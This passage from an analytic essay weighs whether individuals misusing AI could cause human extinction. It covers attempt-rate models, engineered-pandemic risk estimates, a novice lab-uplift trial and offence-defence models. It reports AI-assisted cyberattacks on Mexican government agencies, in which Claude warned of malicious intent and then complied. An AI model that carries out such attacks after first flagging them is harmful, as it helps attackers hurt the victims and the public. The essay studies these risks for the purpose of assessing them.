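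The inputs are guesses, but experience can correct them. If they were right, the chance of a decade without an attempt would be about 1 in 22,000. Ten years without an attempt after the technology became widely available would be strong evidence that there are fewer such people than assumed, or that they are less inclined to act. The absence of attempts before then is weaker evidence, because most of these people could not have made one and may never have considered it.

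The assumption that people act independently is the most likely to be wrong. Violent people copy one another, read the same manifestos and react to the same events. Suppose that nobody tries in nine years out of ten, and that in the tenth some ideology or widely publicised attack raises everyone's chance to 1%. The average is still one attempt a year, but about ten attempts come in the same year. In the extreme case, a single trigger has a 0.1% chance each year of setting off all 1,000 people at once.

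The table also includes the chance of an existential catastrophe, on the assumption that one attempt in 10,000 succeeds in causing one.

| Pattern of attempts | Average attempts a year | Chance of at least one attempt in a year | Chance of an existential catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone acts independently | 1 | 63% | 0.01% |
| Waves, one year in ten | 1 | 10% | 0.01% |
| One trigger sets off all 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |

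Correlation makes an attempt in any given year much less likely but hardly changes the existential risk, because when success is very rare, that risk depends almost entirely on the average number of attempts. This doesn't hold if the attempts affect one another's success. Ten attacks at once might overwhelm hospitals and vaccine makers that could have handled them one at a time, and the risk would then be higher than the table shows. On the other hand, a thousand people who joined one cult might make one attempt between them, which would reduce the average number of attempts a thousandfold.

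A risk of 0.01% a year comes to about 1% over a century. This is far below the near-certainty of an attempt, but it is still a large risk when everyone's lives are at stake. If only one attempt in ten million could be existential, the figure for the century falls to about 0.001%. The estimate depends equally on the number of malicious people and the share of attempts that could be existential. The existential share is much harder to estimate, because researchers can study violent people and their attempts, but there has never been an attack that ended humanity for them to study.

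### What people have done with AI so far

The clearest documented case of one person doing a great deal with AI is the breach of nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* describes the breach using records that investigators recovered from the attacker's servers. The attacker sent 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions, which led the AI system to execute 5,317 commands, about five per prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, helped with the break-ins, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analysed the stolen data.

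SC Media's *Mexico reportedly breached via Claude exploitation* puts the stolen data at 150 gigabytes, including nearly 195 million taxpayer records. That is more than Mexico's population, so the figure can't be a count of living people. Another SC Media report, *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*, attributes about 75% of the remote commands to Claude Code. According to a news report quoted in Bruce Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, the security company Gambit Security, which did the original research, found that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but later complied. Anthropic banned the accounts.

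The campaign that Anthropic labels GTG-1002 is better known but is weaker evidence about individuals, because Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company detected it in mid-September 2025 and described it that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Check Point Research notes that independent researchers disputed the account because Anthropic published no technical evidence that outsiders could check. The Mexican case matters partly because it involved one criminal working in a similar way a few months later, with a record that investigators could examine.

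Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026, and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign platform. A group in China whose members included two undergraduates targeted roughly fifty organisations. Suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. In another breach, they used a software company's systems to reach the data of about 200 of its customers.

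Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its earlier reports support this. One from August 2025 describes ransomware that someone with only basic coding skills made with AI and sold. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studied 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in how well they orchestrate the work rather than in technical skill.

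All this is good evidence that AI lets a few people do work that used to require a larger team. It is weaker evidence about how much AI adds for a complete beginner. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have caused without it, and assesses it by speed, scale and depth. But nobody saw what the same attackers would have done without AI. The Mexican operator's identity and skill are unknown, and one of the Chinese students had already interned at a security company.

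The cases are also unrepresentative. Anthropic chose the most notable ones for its September report, which makes misuse look more impressive than it usually is. But Check Point Research found that every operation it described was discovered through the attacker's carelessness or the AI provider's monitoring, never through the victims' defences. More careful attackers, or those who run open-weight models on their own machines, may never appear in a report. Almost none of Anthropic's cases involved its most capable models, so the cases may understate what the same people could do with better ones.

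None of the break-ins comes close to an attempt at extinction. The people behind them wanted money, secrets or political advantage, which are worth having only if the world carries on. They also worked almost entirely on computers, where an AI system can carry out a step itself, see at once whether it worked and easily try again. Growing and spreading a pathogen, by contrast, involves slow physical work that may fail for reasons the attacker can't see.

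Anthropic's September report includes a category for biological misuse, and the radio station WDBO's coverage of the report mentions a request for Claude's help in making a virus more harmful. Such a request is more relevant to the destruction route than the theft of tax records, because it concerns the kind of weapon Amodei fears most. But the request alone doesn't show that the person wanted to release the virus or could have made it.

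## Whether one attack could end humanity

Premise (3a) is that a single attack could kill everyone or leave the survivors unable to recover. No such attack is on record, so the best anyone can do is break an attempt into the steps it would require and assess how hard each one is.

### Five steps to extinction

To end humanity, an attacker would first have to acquire a weapon capable of killing on that scale. The weapon would then have to reach people everywhere, including those on remote islands and in closed communities. It would have to kill nearly everyone it reached, despite quarantines, treatments and any other measures governments took. Finally, any survivors would have to be too few or too badly placed to rebuild.

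The later steps are harder than they may sound. A disease that killed 95% of the world's people would leave 400 million alive. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, points out in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people. He thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, an attack would have to kill all but one person in two million.

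Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt has a 5% chance of passing each of five steps if it has passed the earlier ones. Its chance of passing all five is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. People who find extinction far-fetched often reason this way. The multiplication is correct as long as each figure assumes success at the earlier steps.

People tend to estimate each step separately, for an average attacker, which can greatly understate the risk. Suppose an attack has five steps and most attackers have a 5% chance at each, but one attempt in 100 comes from a far more capable group with a 50% chance at each. The average chance per step rises only to about 5.5%, and multiplying five of those averages gives about one in two million. But the capable group would succeed about one time in 32, so the true figure across all attempts is about one in 3,200. Multiplying the averages gives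 the wrong answer because the steps are not independent, since the skill that gets an attacker through the first also helps with the rest. Nearly all the danger comes from the rare capable attacker, and a study of typical attackers would miss it.

Success at one step can also make success at another less likely. A disease that killed quickly and obviously would cause more alarm than a mild one, so people would isolate themselves sooner. A more lethal attack might therefore reach fewer people than average, in which case multiplying the averages for each step would overestimate the chance of extinction.

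If AI only raised the attacker's chance of acquiring a weapon from 5% to 50%, the overall chance of success would rise tenfold. If it doubled the chance at each of the five steps, the overall chance would rise 32-fold. An experiment that measures only help with the first step can therefore miss much of AI's possible effect, or greatly overstate the danger if AI doesn't help with the other steps.

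### Which weapons could pass them

In 2025, Vermeer led a RAND study of how AI could cause human extinction. He and his colleagues tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI system could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or deliberate heating of the climate, leaving aside whether it would have a motive to.

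RAND's "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an attacker launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. People are too numerous and spread out to target them all directly. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

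The team judged that climate change from carbon dioxide would not be enough to end humanity either, since people could move towards the poles. But it concluded that enough of some much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, although it was unclear what AI would contribute. Someone would have to organise chemical manufacturing on an enormous scale and hide it from international monitoring. A large state might conceivably do this, but it is hard to imagine a small group doing it.

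Disease was the scenario closest to the usual fear about misuse. The RAND team thought that engineered pathogens might kill almost everyone they reached, but that an attacker would still have to deal with communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk, but concluded that "we cannot rule out the possibility", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

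In each scenario, the AI system would need the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to carry on without human maintainers. A malicious person would supply the aim, which is the requirement that worries people least when a system is well behaved. But the last requirement becomes harder to meet, because someone has to pursue the survivors after society has begun to collapse. A lone attacker would have to stay alive, healthy and equipped to do this himself. If he left it to machines, they would need electricity and repairs from an economy that no longer existed.

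The RAND team also concluded that extinction "would not be a plausible outcome unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". Critch and Tsimerman argue that someone who meant to kill only some people might kill everybody by misjudging a weapon. If RAND is right, such a misjudgement could turn an attack on a city into a global catastrophe but would rarely end humanity, so the main risk of extinction would come from the few attackers who want everyone dead.

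The campaign group Existential Risk Observatory argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the study's conclusion is overconfident. A small team examining three known dangers cannot exclude one that nobody has thought of. The study also considered only complete extinction, not the other half of (3a), in which people survive but never recover. The team acknowledged that survivors of a collapse would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, and that an attacker might combine several methods. The study's findings are therefore better evidence against a quick extinction than against an existential catastrophe in the full sense.

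### Why a cyberattack alone would probably fall short

AI has so far helped criminals most with computer crime, but a cyberattack on its own is usually judged catastrophic rather than existential. Malicious software kills people indirectly, by stopping services they depend on. If it shut down power, water and food distribution across a rich country for months, millions of people might die. But such an attack would do much less harm to subsistence farmers, engineers would start repairs at once, and software that cut the power everywhere would also shut down the computers it ran on.

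Even a permanent loss of electricity would leave people alive. In 1900, nearly all of the world's roughly 1.6 billion people lived without it. The fall from eight billion people to the number such a world could feed would be horrific and might start wars, but a very large population would survive, with libraries, tools and strong reasons to rebuild. An attacker might instead use a cyberattack to set off some other weapon, and whether humanity survived would then depend on what that weapon could do.

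Surveys can obscure the difference between a catastrophe and human extinction. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), experts in an MIT survey gave a 21% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years from AI-assisted cyberattacks, weapons and other mass harm, if companies stayed on their current course. But the survey counted an event as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or had "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify.

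### Three estimates for engineered disease

Disease is therefore the main candidate for (3a). *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) is the best-known attempt to estimate the risk. It begins with reasons to doubt that a disease could end humanity. The disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and evade detection and treatment. There is often an evolutionary tradeoff between how deadly a disease is and how well it spreads, so one that does both extremely well is unlikely to arise naturally. The recorded extinctions from disease are mostly of amphibians, and the only mammal the paper mentions is a species of rat on Christmas Island.

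They are concerned because each dangerous trait occurs at its worst in some disease, though no existing disease combines them all. Some infections kill almost everyone who goes untreated, while others have reached nearly every human community. Biotechnology might allow someone to combine traits that evolution tends to keep apart. They also cite North American populations that nearly vanished after European colonists brought several new diseases. The Western Abenaki, for example, lost 98% of their people. The same loss worldwide would leave 160 million people, which is far from extinction in absolute numbers.

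Millett and Snyder-Beattie then estimate the risk in three ways. The first uses an informal survey from a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risk. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, against 0.05% for a natural one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that these answers were probably subjective and unreliable, and the survey did not correct for who chose to respond.

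Millett and Snyder-Beattie's second estimate starts from a risk assessment of American research on pathogens that could cause pandemics. The assessment put the annual chance of a global pandemic from a laboratory accident at between 0.002% and 0.1%. They double this to include deliberate misuse, which the assessment rated about as serious, and multiply by four because they assume that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. That gives a chance of between 0.016% and 0.8% a year. They then assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be existential, which puts the annual existential risk between 1.6 and 80 in 100 million.

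The first part of this calculation has some evidence behind it, but the last part has almost none. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use a figure of one in 10,000 to cover most of the chain from lethality to recovery. They call it "somewhat arbitrary", though they think it errs on the side of caution. A figure of one in a million would make the result a hundred times smaller, and the laboratory data could not rule it out.

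The third estimate extrapolates from past attacks with a power law. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, earlier research suggested that an attack is about three times less likely each time the number of victims rises tenfold. In symbols, the chance that an attack kills more than *x* people is

P(more than x deaths) = x^(−0.5).

With *x* at five billion, this gives a probability of about 0.000014. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one attack a year, and that 10% of attacks this deadly would lead to extinction through the breakdown of society or other knock-on effects. That makes the annual risk of extinction 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for war, with an exponent of 0.41, gives 0.5 in a million.

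Small changes to the inputs change the estimate a lot. If the exponent were 1, so that an attack with ten times the deaths was a tenth as likely, the estimate for terrorism would be about 70,000 times smaller. The assumption of one attack a year is also high. It comes from a count of 42 bioterrorist incidents over about four decades. Many were hoaxes or threats, and only one killed anybody. Counting only deadly attacks would cut the estimate about fortyfold. The paper's example of an attack with over 1,000 casualties is Aum Shinrikyo's, which injured many people but killed few, so the data seem to mix injuries with deaths. As with Mowshowitz's power law, small attacks are also weak evidence about attacks that would come close to causing extinction.

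Millett and Snyder-Beattie present their figures as first guesses, suitable for comparing orders of magnitude. They add that the models rely on history and so leave out what they regard as the main source of future risk, which is technology that could put advanced biological weapons within many more people's reach. They also argue that uncertainty about a very low estimate is a reason for more concern. If a model puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the risk is really one in 1,000, the overall risk is about eleven in a million. A 1% chance that the risk is really zero would barely change the estimate. The arithmetic is sound, but the argument depends on having some reason to take the one in 1,000 figure seriously.

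### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anyone has supplied such a reason. In *Exaggerating the risks* (2023), he challenges Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* that engineered pandemics have a one in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. The table lists that figure with the others, with annual estimates converted to a chance per century.

| Basis of the estimate | Chance of extinction or existential catastrophe |
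|---|---|
| Ord's judgement | 1 in 30 by 2100 |
| 2008 conference survey | 1 in 50 by 2100 |
| Power law for terrorism | about 1 in 7,000 per century |
| Power law for war | 1 in 20,000 per century |
| Laboratory accidents and misuse | 1 in 12,500 to about 1 in 600,000 per century |

The two highest figures come from asking people what they think, and the others come from explicit models. Ord's estimate is more than 200 times the highest modelled figure. Thorstad thinks even the modelled figures have little credible support.

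Much of Thorstad's criticism is that Ord's evidence concerns smaller disasters. Ord describes pathogens escaping from laboratories, and concludes that even the most secure laboratories are not safe enough for work on diseases that could match the 1918 influenza. Thorstad replies that a repeat of 1918 is not an existential catastrophe. In a long government report on such research, no modelled outbreak caused more than 80 million deaths.

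Thorstad makes a similar point about the Soviet biological weapons programme. Ord stresses that it had 9,000 scientists at its height, but Thorstad quotes an expert who concluded that in 20 years it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. If a superpower's scientists could not make a militarily useful disease, Thorstad sees little reason to expect a small group to make one that ends humanity. The comparison is fair but imperfect, because someone who wants everyone dead does not share an army's need for a weapon it can aim and control.

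He also gives more weight than Ord to society's response. Simple public health measures in Hubei, China, may have reduced COVID-19 cases 67-fold by the end of February 2020, and a vaccine became available during the pandemic. Both examples are relevant to the fourth of the five steps, but neither shows whether such responses would work against a disease designed to defeat them.

Thorstad's deeper objection is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. He holds that the chance of a terrorist attack causing extinction, before considering the details, could be one in ten billion or far lower. Ord asks what will happen when the people able to start a pandemic include a group like Aum, and Thorstad replies that asking this question doesn't amount to an argument. Ord also says that Aum wanted to destroy humanity, as do Millett and Snyder-Beattie, but Thorstad denies this.

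A reader who replied to Thorstad's post noted that Ord's estimate runs to 2100. Amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than in 2023, and we couldn't yet have empirical evidence of this. That is a good reason not to treat the present lack of evidence as proof of safety. But it doesn't support an estimate of one in 30 over one of one in 3,000, and Thorstad is more convincing on the size of the number. AI is relevant because it is the most specific reason anyone has given for expecting the future to differ from the Soviet past.

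### What forecasters expect from AI

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records about that effect. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes how they estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then said how various advances in AI would change their estimates.

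The median expert put the baseline at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Most of the panel expected that to happen after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

The experts also thought safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. If AI allowed half of all non-experts to make a live virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% a year. With the same AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

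*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar range for lone attackers. It estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled an additional 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a complex pathogen. This increase would add about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of roughly two million deaths per epidemic.

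These are serious risks, but they are risks of epidemics that meet the institute's threshold of 100,000 deaths. Extinction would require 80,000 times as many. If one such epidemic in 10,000 were existential, the experts' 0.3% estimate would mean an existential risk of about one in 3.3 million a year, and their 1.5% estimate about one in 670,000. Even these figures are probably too high, since Millett and Snyder-Beattie applied the one-in-10,000 ratio to global pandemics, and an outbreak that kills 100,000 people may never become one.

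There are fewer forecasts of extinction itself. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that in a 2022 tournament on existential risks, generalist "superforecasters" gave lower chances of extinction from biological causes than biorisk experts did. The post *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* cites a group who put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 0.7%, and later at 1%. But the group consisted of 12 graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology, selected partly for their existing concern about these risks, and the post reasonably gives their answer little weight.

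### Novices in a real laboratory

A model that answers questions like a virologist may not give its user a virologist's expertise. At the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* described studies of the subject as "nascent, often speculative in nature", or limited in their methods. A large randomised trial has since directly tested whether models give users such expertise.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them access to either the internet alone or the internet and the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.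 They had the models' safety filters switched off, and the people assessing the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance easily explains the difference. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without.

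The AI group did better on some other measures. They had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the data in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval ranges from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling of success, though the estimated probability that AI helped at all was about 85%.

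This trial is the best public evidence on how much AI helps beginners, but it cannot establish that AI does not help them. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. Participants had about four hours of training in using AI, and those who used it more did no better on the task the researchers could analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

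The design also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or hide what they were doing. They carried out separate tasks and never had to combine them into one project. But the models date from mid-2025, and better ones have appeared since. Hong and colleagues say that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

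Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the trial's outcome. The median forecast was a success rate of 27% with AI and 12% without. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 40% and 30%. Specialists had earlier expected AI to take years longer than it did to pass a written test in virology, and the forecasters in this study then expected it to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. Both errors are reasons to be cautious about forecasts of events that are harder to measure.

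After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their definition included accidental releases, which have little to do with AI-assisted novices. If a repeat of the trial found that AI made people five times as likely to succeed, their median estimate would rise to 0.7%, much less than a fivefold increase. They evidently thought a malicious novice would need more than laboratory skill to cause an epidemic. For an actual repeat in 2026, they expected 7% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, rising to 11% by 2030.

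### Known weapons and new ones

The trial concerned novices, but AI might also help people who are already skilled. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Dario Amodei's fear that those with expertise could cause "even larger-scale destruction than they could before". This possibility matters more for extinction, because if a few skilled people account for most of the danger, helping them a little could increase the risk more than helping thousands of beginners with the first step.

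AI developers draw a related line when they decide how tightly to restrict a model. In September 2026, Anthropic published its safety tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in a system card, which judged that the model had reached the threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons, but not the one for novel weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product. Its concern about known weapons is compatible with Hong and colleagues' finding, because that study tested inexperienced people using older models.

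No known disease combines the traits that extinction would require. A model that helped someone reproduce an existing weapon could contribute to a global catastrophe, but it would probably not enable an attacker to complete all five steps, because previous outbreaks of known diseases have left most of humanity alive. An existential attack would almost certainly need a new weapon and a way to reach people who hid from it.

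The evidence therefore supports (3a) as a possibility, mostly through engineered disease and mostly through weapons that do not yet exist. It supports much more firmly the fear that AI could help somebody kill hundreds of thousands or millions of people. Estimates of the chance of extinction this century, whether several per cent or one in a billion, rely on judgements about future technology. Moving towards the higher figure would be justified if a trial showed that AI could take people through a whole project they could not otherwise complete, or if there were good evidence that a model could help experts design weapons worse than any now known.

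## Whether a threat spread over many people is weaker

Premise (4), that the rest of society could not stop a malicious actor, is easiest to doubt for diffuse misuse, in which many separate actors each hold a small share of the world's AI capability. A terrorist with a powerful AI system may be dangerous, but governments, companies and researchers have far more such systems.

### The case for the defenders

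The defenders' most obvious advantage is scale. Hardly anyone wants mass murder, so nearly all of the world's AI belongs to people who would use it to prevent an attack, or at least not to help with one. Martin (2024), in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a survey of disaster scenarios, suggests that the greater scale of protective AI systems could give defenders an overall advantage. He also thinks it is feasible to detect dangerous activity by AI.

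Defenders can also act first, because the developer of a new model has it before any criminal does and can use it to find and repair weak points in software before releasing the model. Defenders can cooperate openly, so a vaccine or software patch that one group develops can protect people everywhere. Malicious people have to hide from the police, which makes it hard for them to find one another, share equipment or ask for help.

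Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, is worried about existential risk but takes this objection seriously. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) imagines a cultist asking a superintelligence for a deadly virus. He thinks the best sceptical reply is that people would control virus-making equipment, screen orders for genetic material and send in the police, with superintelligence to help them. Societies usually allow innovation and deal with problems as they arise. For every failure like leaded petrol or asbestos, Nielsen says there are thousands of innovations whose early problems institutions largely overcame.

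If the objection is right, giving everyone ten times as much AI would not help attackers overall, because defenders would also have ten times as much.

### A toy model

A toy model with invented inputs makes the objection more precise. Let *s* be the attacker's share of the world's AI capability, and *f* the fraction of everyone else's capability that goes into defence. The defenders then have f(1 − s) to set against the attacker's *s*. Let *k* be the offence advantage, meaning the number of units of defence that one unit of attack can overcome. The attack succeeds if

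k > f(1 − s) / s.

If an attacker has 0.1% of the world's AI and the world uses 1% of the rest for defence, the defenders have about ten times his capability, so he needs an offence advantage of about 10. If he has 30% and the world uses 10% of the rest for defence, he needs an advantage of only about 0.23, which means he can win even if attacking is four times as hard as defending.

| Attacker's share of the world's AI | *k* needed if 1% of the rest goes to defence | *k* needed if 10% does |
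|---|---|---|
| An equal share among eight billion people | 80 million | 800 million |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | 0.023 | 0.23 |

Even a 0.1% share is enormous for one person, as much as eight million people would have together if everyone had the same amount. The objection is therefore very strong against ordinary individuals, as long as the amount of AI on each side decides the result. But it depends on capability staying spread out, because concentration can make a weak threat strong even if nobody invents a better weapon. If one actor's share rises from 0.1% to 30%, the offence advantage he needs falls more than 400-fold, or more than 40-fold if the defenders respond by devoting ten times as large a fraction of their AI to defence.

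Among other simplifications, the model treats the conflict as a single contest, but defenders usually have many places to protect. If they divide their effort equally among 1,000 targets and the attacker can choose one, the advantage the attacker needs falls from 10 to 0.01. This helps explain why terrorists can succeed at all against much stronger states. But defeating one target would not end humanity unless the harm then spread by itself, as a contagious disease does.

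The model also considers only shares of total capability, although some tasks take a fixed amount. Suppose designing a certain weapon takes ten times the capability an attacker has today. If everyone's capability grows a hundredfold, his share stays the same, but he now has ten times what he needs. The defenders' capability has also grown a hundredfold, but this protects them only if more AI can produce a defence. Finally, the model assumes that everyone else works together and knows what to defend against. Rival states may not share what they know, and effort spent guarding against the wrong attack is wasted.

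### Technologies that might favour a lone attacker

In the toy model, no amount of defence is enough if *k* is large enough. Even if everyone else devoted all their AI to defence (*f* = 1), an attacker with 0.1% of the total would win if *k* were above 999. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks whether some future technology could favour attackers that heavily.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed), but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an alternative history in which anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He regards it as luck that real nuclear weapons need materials that are hard to produce.

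In the alternative history, hundreds of people acting separately could ruin a civilisation. One might destroy a city out of hatred, another for ransom and another to see what would happen. Bostrom also points out that a more destructive weapon could be harder to make and still pose this threat. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could make a disease that killed billions, a single release would be enough to ruin civilisation.

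The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone opposes, and the world cannot reliably solve global problems of cooperation. People's motives also vary widely, and some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

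"Devastation" here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people (1.2 billion today), or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from such a global catastrophe, so the hypothesis could be true even if no lone attacker could ever cause an existential one. Bostrom mentions an existential version but uses a lower threshold because extreme precautions might be justified against harms well short of extinction. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

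He also argues that making malicious people rarer would help only a little. If a technology of this kind appeared, halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause devastation. Suppose the number required is equally likely to fall in any of five ranges, each ten times higher than the last. Halving the number of attackers then prevents disaster only if the number required lies between half the original number of attackers and all of them, which has a probability of about 6%.

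In the earlier calculation, existential risk was proportional to the number of attempts because success was so rare. But if a technology made success easy, a single willing person might be enough, and removing half of several thousand such people would hardly reduce the risk.

Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". One candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Some scientists believe immune systems would fail to recognise them, and they could spread unchecked. Many researchers who had been working towards mirror life have publicly given it up. Nielsen accepts that nobody knows of any recipe for ruin yet, but he worries that AI could quickly uncover one that people would otherwise have taken centuries to find, or never found.

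He answers the sceptic that nothing requires attack and defence to be equally difficult. The defenders' extra AI can speed up the search for a countermeasure, but there may not be one. He also thinks that dealing with problems as they arise will work well in the short term and less well later, because institutions need time to adapt and may not have it if an advance is sudden. Even experts can fail to foresee such an advance. Admiral William Leahy, an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

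This argument is a good reply to the claim that the defenders' larger share settles the matter, but it is not evidence that a recipe for ruin exists. Martin looked for technologies that could spread widely and easily be used for mass destruction. He found a few dangerous ones, but none that could do global damage without running into shortages of materials.

In one of Martin's scenarios, "21st Century Visigoths", cheap drones, cyberweapons and biological weapons spread to millions of people, defences arrive too slowly, and a terrorist cell releases a disease that kills more than half of humanity. The survivors have to rebuild while others still know how to make the same weapons. Martin gives the scenario 5 out of 10 for plausibility and 8 out of 10 for the chance of existential catastrophe if it happens. These are intuitive scores, not probabilities, and he warns that the scenario may rest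 on "overly pessimistic assumptions" about how defenders would respond.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest

The offence advantage may change as AI improves. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In both, growing investment by the two sides favours the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high.

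A much simpler example than theirs shows how this can happen. A program has ten hidden flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them separately, and each has the same chance *p* of finding any given flaw. The attacker gets in if he finds at least one that the defender has missed, which has a probability of

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰.

| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Attacker's chance of getting in |
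|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

When neither side searches much, the attacker seldom finds anything. When both search moderately well, they find different flaws, and the attacker needs only one. When both search almost exhaustively, the defender repairs nearly every flaw. If the defender has a 90% chance of finding each flaw and the attacker only 1%, the attacker's chance of getting in is about 1%, which is the situation the objection describes.

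Garfinkel and Dafoe's result gives some reason for optimism about computer security in the long run, but less about the years before then, when AI may be good enough to find many flaws but not good enough to find nearly all of them. The example also assumes that the defender repairs every flaw he finds and that the program never changes. Real organisations run old software for years, and programmers add new flaws with new code.

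Biology fits the pattern less well. A company can repair a program on millions of computers overnight, but nobody can do the same for the human immune system. Attackers can also design new pathogens, so defenders cannot work through a fixed list of threats.

### Favouring defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* that people should speed up technologies that make defence easier. He calls this approach "d/acc". His examples include cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, vaccines and more secure software.

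In the toy model, these technologies reduce *k*, which can work even when raising *f* cannot. Clean indoor air, for example, would hinder the spread of many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has designed yet, so defenders would not have to guess which pathogen an attacker might choose.

Buterin also prefers defence for a political reason. Where people can easily defend themselves, they have less need for a powerful ruler to protect them, and he thinks freer forms of government can flourish. His example is Switzerland, with its mountains. If he is right, the world could become safer from malicious individuals without becoming more vulnerable to whoever is in charge.

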